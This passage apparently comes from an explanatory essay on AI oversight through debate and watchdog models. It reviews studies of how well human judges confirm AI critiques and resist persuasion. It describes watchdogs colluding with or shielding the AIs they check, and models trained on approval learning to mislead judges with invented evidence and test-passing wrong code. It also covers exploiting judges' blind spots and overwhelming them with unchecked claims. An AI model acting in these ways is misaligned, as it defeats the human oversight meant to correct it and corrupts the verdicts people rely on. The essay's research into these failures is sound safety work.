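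They measure stability with a number, ρ. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρ·ε of being wrong. Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two-thirds of them did. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. In a chain of reasoning where every step must hold, ρ equals the number of steps.

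Long chains are therefore a problem even for an honest actor. If the watchdog spreads its doubt evenly over 1,024 claims, it gives each one a 99.9% chance of being true. An honest actor that calls this too low gains only about 0.001 when the judge confirms the claim. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, the actor loses about 0.009 on average. With four claims, the actor would still gain 0.24 on average with the same judge. The proof treats human judgment as correct, and for long chains real judges would have to be almost always correct.

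The number of claims in each split, q, must also be small, because the limit on the watchdog's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q). This factor is 4,096 for four claims and more than a billion for ten.

In software, an actor could make its argument more stable by supplying many tests. Each test might be weak evidence that the code works, but together they could be strong enough that a few failures wouldn't change the conclusion. The tests would need to be independent, since twenty tests run on the same faulty simulator can all be wrong at once. It is an open question whether most correct arguments about real AI behaviour can take this form.

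### When no accusation reaches the judge

Prover-estimator debate assumes that the watchdog loses whenever the actor gains. A watchdog with unintended aims might do better by cooperating with the actor. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky worried that auditing AIs might serve such aims best by not warning people about the most important problems they find. Shared blind spots can also keep a watchdog silent, even if it isn't cooperating. If both models learned from similar data, both may treat a dangerous practice as normal, and the judge then has no accusation to assess.

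Karnofsky proposed varying the AIs that check one another, and suggested that some could have limits that make them less dangerous as well as less capable. A powerful AI would then have to deceive both people and a range of weaker systems with different strengths.

Even varied watchdogs may share some blind spots. Suppose five watchdogs each catch 60% of dangers, but none of them can detect a particular 10%. If their failures are otherwise independent, at least one of them catches about 89.6% of dangers. Fifty such watchdogs would catch 90%, and adding more could not raise that figure. Training could also lower it, because the actor gets no penalty for dangers in the blind spot and may learn to produce more of them.

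Rewarding a watchdog for accusations that judges accept can discourage it from colluding. But that incentive can disappear if judges reject most true accusations. Rewards also don't help a watchdog report dangers it can't recognise.

Prover-estimator debate is also in some tension with using a variety of models as watchdogs. In their proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the watchdog's strategy by repeatedly playing the actor against itself. A watchdog built this way stays close to the actor's level but is also likely to share its blind spots. Different models might notice more, but might be unable to match the actor in an argument.

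### Setting one powerful AI against another

In *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to using one AI to restrain another. He opens with a comic passage about an engineer who reads proposals to let software detect and correct the errors of unreliable hardware. Because software barely works even on good hardware, he compares this to asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from terrorising Japan, when it would be better to avoid playing with monsters at all. On this argument, a watchdog AI strong enough to restrain a dangerous actor may itself be something people neither understand nor control.

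The hardware comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because hardware faults mostly happen by chance. Storage systems routinely use checksums and error-correcting codes to detect and repair these faults, and these methods work well. But an actor in training shifts towards whatever its watchdog misses, so its failures could become harder to catch, unlike those of a failing disk.

A forum contributor called Eli also replied to Wentworth in a discussion of the post. Eli was most optimistic about using weaker AIs to align stronger ones, and argued that researchers already relied on AI. Google Search used a language model called BERT, and a planned tool for searching alignment research would use GPT-3. These examples show that AI can help with safety research, but they are little evidence of whether it can restrain a stronger system that produces misleading arguments. A poor search result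 usually does limited harm, and a researcher can open the next one.

A more cautious version of Eli's idea proceeds in small steps. People start with a system they understand well enough to trust, and use it to check one that is slightly more capable. If the new system passes, they use it to help check the next. Development stops if a check can't establish that the next system is trustworthy. But errors accumulate. If each check has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row are right is 60%. A single wrong approval also means that an untrustworthy system is used for the next check.

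A stronger reply is that the watchdog doesn't need Godzilla's powers. Developers can limit it to reading transcripts and writing accusations. A bad watchdog could then waste the judges' time, get good work thrown away or let dangers pass, but it couldn't attack anything directly. This protection depends on the judges being able to reject false accusations. If they uphold whatever the watchdog reports, it in effect makes the decisions, and Wentworth's objection applies in full.

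### Treating unsettled disputes as a warning

When judges can't settle individual disputes between AIs, one proposed fallback is to treat a large number of unsettled disputes as evidence that the AIs are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. If two AIs contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. People could then stop and investigate without first working out which AI is wrong.

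A flood is stronger evidence of danger when harmless actors rarely produce one. Suppose an actor has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and dangerous actors produce a flood 80% of the time. If harmless actors produce one 5% of the time, a flood raises the chance of danger to 64%. If they produce one 40% of the time, it raises the chance only to 18%.

A watchdog may well flood a harmless actor with accusations. Two honest AIs may disagree because a question is hard, and a long argument can draw endless objections even when it is correct. The watchdog may also have learned that it is rewarded for accusations on subjects judges cannot check. If a flood of accusations automatically shut the actor down, a badly trained watchdog could remove a safe system by making enough of them, much as the models in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations removed their competitors with false reports.

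Developers could estimate the normal number of unsettled disputes by running the watchdog on actors whose behaviour they already know. A sharp rise above that level would be a good reason to pause the actor and bring in more experts. Developers still wouldn't know which AI to reward, so they would have to delay training on those cases. A low number of disputes would not be reassuring, because AIs that collude or share a blind spot may produce hardly any.

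## How well people confirm real faults that an AI points out

Optimists expect a judge to recognise a fault once a watchdog points it out, even if the judge would have missed it alone. Researchers have tested this since 2022 by giving people critiques of summaries, code and research papers. Few of these critiques concern dangerous behaviour, but each has the form of an accusation because it claims that a particular piece of work has a particular fault.

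### Flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to point out flaws in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a story or article. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

The judges were paid labellers, who had to list every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those with critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. When the model had written the summary, labellers found a flaw in 54% of cases alone and 78% with critiques.

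A longer list of flaws could just mean that labellers accepted false critiques. To test this, the researchers asked some people to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect, and to record the flaw. Labellers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and those with critiques found it 45%.

The writers of the misleading summaries also checked the other flaws that labellers reported. They judged 73% of these flaws valid when labellers had worked alone and 71% when labellers had seen critiques. The critiques therefore barely reduced labellers' accuracy, but labellers who saw them reported more flaws, including more invalid ones. Valid flaws rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

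The 45% is not a true-uphold rate. A labeller could miss the planted flaw by rejecting a correct critique, but also because no critique mentioned it. Let g be the share of planted flaws that the critiques mentioned, and suppose that labellers found 27% of the rest by themselves. Then

g·s + (1 − g)·0.27 = 0.45

If the critiques mentioned 30% of the planted flaws, labellers upheld 87% of those critiques, but if the critiques mentioned 80%, labellers upheld only about half. The result could therefore come from good judges working with a weak watchdog or from poor judges working with a strong one.

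Labellers' agreement rates also count against the idea that critiques are easier to judge than the work itself. When two labellers compared the same pair of critiques, they agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared summaries. But this may not hold for harder work, since people needed at most about ten minutes to evaluate a summary.

### Bugs in code

Code makes it easier to establish which faults are real. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. They used this material to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that critiques code. Other programmers, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed altered programs without help. They could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Both CriticGPT and ordinary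 ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "safedir", but it checked only that the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. A judge can confirm this within a minute by creating such a folder. CriticGPT also criticised the program for opening files only for reading, although the task required nothing else.

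The models made many more trivial complaints than people did and reported more bugs that didn't exist. Each extra claim makes a critique more likely to name the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. Suppose each claim independently has a 10% chance of naming the real bug and a 20% chance of being invented. A critique with four claims then names the real bug 34% of the time and includes an invented one 59% of the time. With eight claims, the figures are 57% and 83%.

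McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques for each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

quality score + λ × number of passages criticised

The quality score came from a model trained to predict human ratings. A larger λ favours longer critiques, which identify more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. The researchers didn't know which value of λ would be best for training.

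The study also tested teams, in which a programmer edited a draft critique from CriticGPT. Programmers often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. The finished critiques covered the serious bugs more completely than those of programmers working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. CriticGPT alone did not achieve as good a trade-off between coverage and invented bugs at any setting of λ. So the programmers rejected some of the false claims but not all, since the teams still reported more invented bugs than programmers working alone.

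The researchers also tested whether critiques reveal faults that a person has already missed. They took answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critic had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic may have picked out worse answers, which would explain some of the difference, and some reviewers may have accepted wrong critiques.

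In one experiment that could rule out that second possibility, programmers saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and couldn't run either program. Giving them a critique of each solution didn't significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the critic had missed the bugs. They had generated many solutions to get a correct one, but only one critique of each. The experiment therefore suggests that critiques that miss the fault don't help, but it doesn't show how well the programmers would have judged critiques that named it.

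### Critiques of critiques

A judge who can't assess a critique might ask for a critique of it. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether each further level is easier to judge. They recruited 32 graduates and used multiple-choice exam questions with known answers, 64 per exam. Some participants answered a question directly. Others read two people's answers, explained what was wrong with them and gave their own. A third group read both answers and two of these critiques before answering.

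The share of correct answers rose at each level:

| Exam | Answering directly | After reading two answers | After also reading two critiques | Best majority vote for the same effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
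| Civil service test | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Most of this gain comes from having more people work on the question. A participant who reads two answers and two critiques uses the work of four others. The last column shows the result of putting a similar amount of work into a simple vote, either on direct answers or on critiques. One question is worth about 1.6 percentage points, so reading the critiques beat the vote by two or three questions in mathematics and by at most one in the other exams.

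Wen and colleagues then replaced the human answers and critiques with those of two AI models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B. They chose harder questions, on which the models did better than the participants. In mathematics, participants working alone got 43.8% right, and the larger model got 63.3%. Participants who read two of its answers reached 68.8%. Adding the model's critiques raised this to 70.3%, and adding its critiques of those critiques lowered it to 65.6%.

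Across both models and two exams, participants improved mostly by reading the AI's answers. Adding its critiques changed the number of questions they answered correctly by between −2 and +5 out of 64, and a further level of critique made three of the four results worse. At every level, participants' final accuracy was between 1.6 points below and 8.6 points above that of the AI outputs they had just read. With so few questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. These results suggest that people can judge work somewhat beyond their own ability, but give little reason to expect that long chains of critiques would help them much more.

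### The right verdict for the wrong reason

None of the experiments so far cleanly separates how often judges reject true claims from how often they accept false ones. Estimating both rates requires claims about the same work, some known to be true and others known to be false. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built five collections of this kind in *FindTheFlaws*, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language.

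The programming collection contains human-written programs that solved a problem and versions into which GPT-4 had introduced a bug, with each bug confirmed by tests. GPT-4 then wrote one argument that each program worked and one that it didn't. Two programmers judged each program and supplied test cases to support their verdict. They read the two arguments only after that, and noted any mistakes. A computer science lecturer settled the cases where the programmers disagreed with each other or with the expected answer.

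The collection allows three comparisons with the ground truth:

- Experts correctly judged whether a program worked in 98.4% of 633 cases.
- They accepted 93.4% of the arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program, and 8.4% of those that reached the wrong one.
- When an argument reached the wrong conclusion, their account of what was wrong with it matched another expert's in 59.6% of cases.

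The middle result is the closest to a measurement of s and f. If judges had s = 0.934 and f = 0.084, and the penalty for a rejected accusation equalled the reward for an accepted one, a watchdog would gain by accusing whenever the probability of danger exceeded 0.49. But the arguments included defences of programs as well as accusations. The programmers who built the collection had also tested each program before reading the arguments about it, so the rates probably describe people who already knew the answer. A judge who relies on the accusation to find the fault may do worse.

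The experts had most difficulty with arguments that reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. For 314 of these, their accounts of the mistake matched only 26.4% of the time. The true figure may be higher, because two experts can describe the same mistake differently and a language model decided whether the descriptions matched. But when Recchia and colleagues read common failures, they found that people and models often missed subtle errors in arguments with correct conclusions.

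Such errors matter when a company uses the verdicts to train the watchdog. Suppose the watchdog says that customers can be charged twice because the actor deleted a check, but the real cause is a timing error elsewhere in the code. An engineer runs a test, sees a double charge and upholds the accusation. The company restores the check, but customers can still be charged twice, and training has rewarded the watchdog for a false explanation.

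Experts did much worse in medicine, where no test could show whether an answer was right. Clinicians evaluated long answers to exam questions that GPT-4 had mostly got wrong. They could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each answer. Individual clinicians accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 56% of the flawed ones. They were not shown any accusations, so the result measures how many faults experts miss without a watchdog's help, not how many they would confirm with it.

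### What a model can recognise but not explain

The gap that Leike reported between the flaws a model can detect and those it points out comes from the study by Saunders and colleagues, which he co-wrote. Their model wrote two summaries for the same question, and they chose between them in two ways:

1. **By recognition.** The model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the one with the lower estimate.
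2. **By explanation.** The model wrote a critique of each summary, a person rated how serious the flaw was, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious flaw. An invalid critique counted as no flaw.

If recognition selects better summaries than explanation does, the model's estimates contain information that its critiques leave out. This was the result for summaries.

Results on four artificial tasks were mixed. Recognising faults worked better than explaining them on a logic puzzle, but explaining them worked better on addition and reading comprehension. On the addition task, a complete explanation can be as short as "the third digit should be 4". Explanation also had an advantage in this test because a checker discarded the invalid critiques, which gave away some of the answer.

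Sometimes the missing information is only a general sign of poor quality. Saunders and colleagues noted that a model might mark a summary down because it recognises the style of a writer whose summaries are often poor, without having found anything wrong with this one.

Later work found gaps in both directions between recognising a fault and explaining it. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether somebody had tampered with a program. In the tenth of cases where the best classifier was most confidently wrong, critic models still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so a model can explain faults that a similar model fails to recognise. Recchia and colleagues compared several models on postgraduate science questions. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at naming the first error. The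 gap therefore depends on the model and the task, and developers would have to measure it for each watchdog.

### Accusations about published papers and real software

Experiments with planted faults have a known answer, but the faults may differ from natural ones. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) looked for real errors in published AI research. Its checker used GPT-5 first to list possible mistakes and then to remove false ones. It considered only objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations.

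The researchers themselves checked 316 of the AI checker's claims, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263 (83.2%). Some claims were easy to settle. For example, the checker reported that one paper gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million, which a reviewer can look up. To judge another claim, about a step in a graph proof, the reviewer has to understand what the theorem assumes.

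The share of accusations that judges uphold can differ from the share that are true, called the precision. Replacing p with the precision in the earlier formula for the chance that a judge upholds an accusation gives the size of the difference. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, an uphold rate of 83.2% means that about 87% of the claims were true. If f is 0.5 instead, only 74% were. Bianchi and colleagues had no separate ground truth for these claims, and they were checking their own tool. In a second test, they planted 90 errors in copies of papers that some of them had co-written, so they knew what the errors were. The checker found 60% of the planted errors.

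A larger case began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as strikingly capable at computer security. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic used it to search widely used software for vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker could exploit). The model's reports resemble a watchdog's accusations, except that the code came from existing software projects rather than from an actor in training.

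Anthropic reported the results of checking 1,752 vulnerabilities that Mythos had rated high or critical in severity. One of six independent security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed each vulnerability. They judged 1,587, or 90.6%, to be real. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* gives a rate of 90.8% for a larger set of 1,900.

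Security specialists can often test such a report by giving the program the input that supposedly breaks it, so a false report is hard to sustain under a careful check. According to Help Net Security, the software's maintainers had received 1,596 reports by 22 May 2026 and acknowledged 1,451 of them, and 97 fixes were in place. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 202 fixed findings five months into the project. A fix is better evidence that a fault is real than an acknowledgement is, because a maintainer may acknowledge a report before checking it.

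These figures still depend on which reports the firms received. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the remaining 21,119, and their precision could be lower if the company sent the clearest reports first. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called it a big problem that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing the details.

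In both cases, judges and AI agreed more about whether a fault existed than about how serious it was. The reviewers rated only 1,094 of the Mythos vulnerabilities as high or critical, so nearly a third of the real ones were less severe than the model had estimated. In the study of AI papers, the checker or the reviewers classed 100 of the confirmed mistakes as potentially substantive, but they agreed on only 62 of them.

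### From faulty work to dangerous conduct

People most reliably confirmed faults that were in one place, such as a line of code or a formula, and in a subject they knew. They could often run a test or look up the answer. Some accusations of dangerous conduct share these features, such as the earlier one about a line that sends passwords to an outside server. For these, the programming experts' 93% and 8% are a reasonable first guess at s and f.

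There is much less reason to expect such good rates without a test. Suppose the watchdog claims that an actor's advice to a hospital would lead doctors to miss a rare infection. The judge is then more like the clinicians, who accepted more than half of the flawed answers. A specific accusation might help because the judge would know which sentence to examine, but none of these studies measured how much it helps in medicine.

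Many dangers also aren't confined to one place. McAleese and colleagues noted that complex bugs, which they didn't study, can extend over many lines and be hard to explain. The programs they studied were short, whereas an AI agent's transcript may contain hundreds of steps.

A fault can also be an omission. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. An actor that never warns a user about a risk leaves the same kind of gap. If it instead deletes an existing warning, the transcript records the deletion, and a watchdog can show that to the judge.

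In some of the experiments, people tried to make faults hard to find. Even with the critiques, Saunders and colleagues' labellers missed 55% of the flaws in deliberately misleading summaries. The programmers who inserted bugs for McAleese and colleagues had to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. But nobody in these experiments defended the work once a fault had been pointed out, whereas the actor in a debate does.

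## How often people are persuaded into a wrong verdict

When the actor answers an accusation, the judge has two accounts to weigh, and training rewards whichever AI the judge believes. The judge may uphold a false accusation because the watchdog is convincing, which raises the false-uphold rate f, or reject a true one because the actor is convincing, which lowers the true-uphold rate s. Optimists expect the truth to be easier to argue for, while sceptics expect the more skilful arguer to win.

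### Training a model to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training a model to win people's approval affects their judgement. (This is a different group from the Wen and colleagues who tested critiques of critiques.) In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then reward the first model for answers that the second one scores highly.

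The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The judges also had the passage, but only three minutes, enough to read a small part of it. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and the judges had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own test cases. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts.

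Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, one using ratings of answers to the same kind of question and the other using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots' replies. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest official tests. In a pilot study, people had similarly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

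| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after training | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. In the top row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

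Judges of programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the extra errors. Nor did a few gullible people produce the result, since between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the training. When the researchers rewarded a model for correct answers instead of approval, its answers improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The harm therefore came from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning itself.

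After training on approval, the reading model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and some of that evidence was invented. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' tests. For one problem, its wrong program passed 26.8% of the official tests but every test the judge wrote, while the untrained model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the judge's first test.

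These were small models from 2023, and the judges had little time and nobody to point out the errors to them, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a careful judge would do with a watchdog's help. But no one had instructed the models to mislead, and the Chatbot Arena votes were an ordinary source of training data.

### Why an actor and a watchdog face the same pressure

The models in this experiment became misleading because a wrong answer that convinced people received the same reward as a right one. Rewards based on a judge's verdicts create the same incentive. Suppose the agent that deleted the check against double charging tries several defences during training. The judge upholds the accusation when the agent admits the mistake, but believes the agent when it claims that the bank rejects repeated charges. Training then reinforces that claim, whether or not it is true. Training also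 reinforces a watchdog's false accusation if the judge believes it.

The earlier model of the watchdog's rewards shows how much damage a rise like the one in the table could do. It assumes here that judges uphold 80% of true accusations, and that the watchdog gains one point when an accusation is upheld and loses one when it is rejected. If judges uphold 41% of false accusations, the watchdog gains on average by accusing only when the chance of danger is above 23%. If they uphold 65.1%, it gains an average of 0.30 points even from an accusation that is certainly false. At the programming judges' rate of 47.9%, it loses an average of 0.04 points on such an accusation, but gains by accusing whenever the chance of danger is above about 7%.

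A similar improvement in the actor's false defences would stop the watchdog from reporting dangers. If judges accept 41% of those defences, they uphold the other 59% of true accusations, and a watchdog that is certain of a danger gains an average of 0.18 by reporting it, but it loses an average of 0.30 if judges accept 65.1%.

These calculations treat each AI as if it argued alone. In a dispute, the watchdog can attack a false defence and the actor can attack a false accusation, so training makes both the lies and the replies to them more convincing. The effect on verdicts depends on whether training helps the liar or its opponent more, which experiments on debate have tested.

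### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Such an experiment needs judges who know less than the debaters, but also known correct answers to check the verdicts against. Researchers at New York University got both in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* by hiding a text from the judges. Two people read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge saw the question, the two answers and what the debaters wrote. Debaters could quote short passages, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge could trust them. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or accepted a small penalty to continue.

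Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and in 74% of sessions with a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise. Dishonest advisers deceived them 40% of the time. If the sessions split evenly between honest and dishonest advisers, judges must have believed about 88% of the honest ones. In the terms used for accusations, s = 0.88 and f = 0.40, so these judges accepted most true claims but also many false ones.

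When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate made no detectable difference to judges' accuracy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of sessions with GPT-4 as a single adviser. In the single-adviser sessions, GPT-4 was poor at misleading judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters by making them more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one it rated most likely to convince a judge. The researchers trained and selected 21 human judges from a group of 30. These judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with only the question and the two answers. They were no more accurate when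 they could question the debaters than when they read a finished debate.

Half of the claims in each study were true, so a judge's accuracy is (s + 1 − f)/2, and s − f equals 2 × accuracy − 1. This difference also determines how strongly a penalty deters an actor.

| Study and debaters | Judge's help | Correct verdicts | s − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people | Single adviser | 74% | 0.48 |
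| | Debate | 84% | 0.68 |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, GPT-4 | Single adviser | 80% | 0.60 |
| | Debate | 78% | 0.56 |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | None | 60% | 0.20 |
| | Single adviser | 78% | 0.56 |
| | Debate | 88% | 0.76 |

Debate did not always help. In two 2022 papers cited by Khan and colleagues, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions.

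### Does more persuasive skill help the truth?

In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the arguing AIs were. As debaters became more persuasive, they improved more when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, and the judges became more accurate. With a single adviser, greater persuasiveness made the judges less accurate. This fits the findings of Wen and colleagues, whose models also argued without an opponent.

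*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) described early results from actual training that suggest the same thing. The debaters and the judge were all versions of the model Claude 2. Training made the debaters better at winning and the judge more accurate, though the judge's accuracy was still unimpressive. None of this directly shows that human judges would become more accurate as the debaters improved, because the human trials didn't vary the debaters' skill in the same way.

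The New York researchers read the debates that their human judges got wrong, about two dozen, and marked every cause of error they could find. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie. The researchers blamed rhetoric and style in only 8%. When judges consulted a single adviser instead, the main problem was that they couldn't get a dishonest adviser to reveal the decisive evidence, which happened in 52% of the errors.

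The judges' mistakes seem to have come more from missing or ignored evidence than from the debaters' eloquence. That is encouraging, since a better watchdog would leave out less evidence. But the dishonest debaters were improvising, and an AI might learn tricks in training that they did not find.

The judges' confidence only partly predicted whether they were right. Bowman's scheme rewards debaters according to the judge's confidence and asks judges to stay at 50–50 unless they see proof, so a merely plausible case would bring little reward. In Khan and colleagues' debates, discarding verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. But in the New York debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were still wrong 12% of the time. Bowman said that after months of practice and careful work on the method, judges had confidently chosen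 the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions.

He also worried that people might have blind spots that no amount of training removes, such as a kind of argument that fools them every time. An average over many questions can hide such a weakness. An actor in training would be rewarded each time it happened to use such an argument, and would come to use it more.

### Why a hidden story may flatter debate

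The judges in these experiments could understand the story as well as the debaters could. They only lacked information, and the right sentence from the story might settle the question. Quoting the right file doesn't help a judge in the same way when the dispute is about whether missing training examples will make a future model less honest.

The judges' accuracy also depended heavily on the guarantee that quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges were less accurate with the debaters' arguments alone than with arguments and quotations together, and most accurate with the quotations alone. The debaters' prose therefore helped the dishonest side. A judge ruling on a real accusation would need a copy of the transcript as reliable as those quotations.

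Other features made the task easier than many real disputes. Every question had an answer that careful readers agreed on. Judges knew that exactly one side was right, and in 91% of the New York debates they began with almost no opinion. A short story leaves little room for obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither side can locate. Khan and colleagues' models often gave up when they had to defend a wrong answer, probably because their developers had trained them to be honest. A model more prone to deceive might defend wrong answers better.

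The judges couldn't open the story, whereas a judge who doubts a watchdog's quotation can usually read the transcript around it. In that respect, their task was harder than real cases would be. The New York researchers also left out questions that one or two sentences of the story would have settled.

Access to the text may matter less than having an opponent who shows where to look. Wen and colleagues took their reading questions from the same collection, QuALITY, and let judges search the passage. After the training on similar answers, those judges were wrong 58.5% of the time. Judges who never saw the story but read a debate were wrong 12% to 22% of the time, depending on the study and the debaters. The two groups also differed in other ways, including the models, the time allowed and the choice of questions, so we can't attribute the whole difference to debate.

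Bowman proposed testing debate on graduate-level science questions, where a quotation is less likely to give the judge the knowledge they lack. Specialists can answer these questions, but scientists from other fields mostly can't, even with half an hour and a search engine. He did not yet have models good enough to debate them.

### The persuasive power of recent models

The AI debaters in these experiments date from 2023, and later models argue much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several groups of human persuaders. Members of the public rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about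 something unrelated to politics.

Ordinary members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points on average, elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3, and the AI by about 13. Some of the debaters came back after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then moved opinions by 9.7 points, about 4 fewer than the AI. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

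The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could say. It answered in under a second and wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of claims that were false.

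These figures measure changes of opinion about policies, not rates of wrong verdicts. No fact settles whether a policy deserves 40 points or 60, and someone who changes their mind after hearing new facts may be reasoning well. The participants weren't asked to find the truth or paid for finding it, and nobody argued the other side. They also weren't judging a claim about a file they could open. If a watchdog reports that line 412 deletes a check, the judge can look at the file, and its contents don't depend on how persuasive the watchdog is.

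The findings are more worrying for claims that judges don't look up. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, about as long as the engineer in the payment example had. In that time, a judge could spend 23 seconds checking each of 37 claims, or 70 seconds checking each of 12. An AI could therefore win by making more claims than the judge can check, even if each one is simple. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to evaluate the claims critically.

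The debate experiments largely excluded this tactic. Khan and colleagues limited each debate to 900 words across both sides, whereas the AI in the persuasion study wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation. The 88% accuracy therefore comes from debates in which neither AI could use the main advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

Most of the persuasion had worn off when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The fading would do little to help a judge, because by then the ruling may already have been used to train both AIs.

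### Several judges reading one critique

A company might ask several people to judge each accusation, so that one person's mistake doesn't decide the case. As with using several watchdogs, this works best if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. If the same accusations mislead all three, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time.

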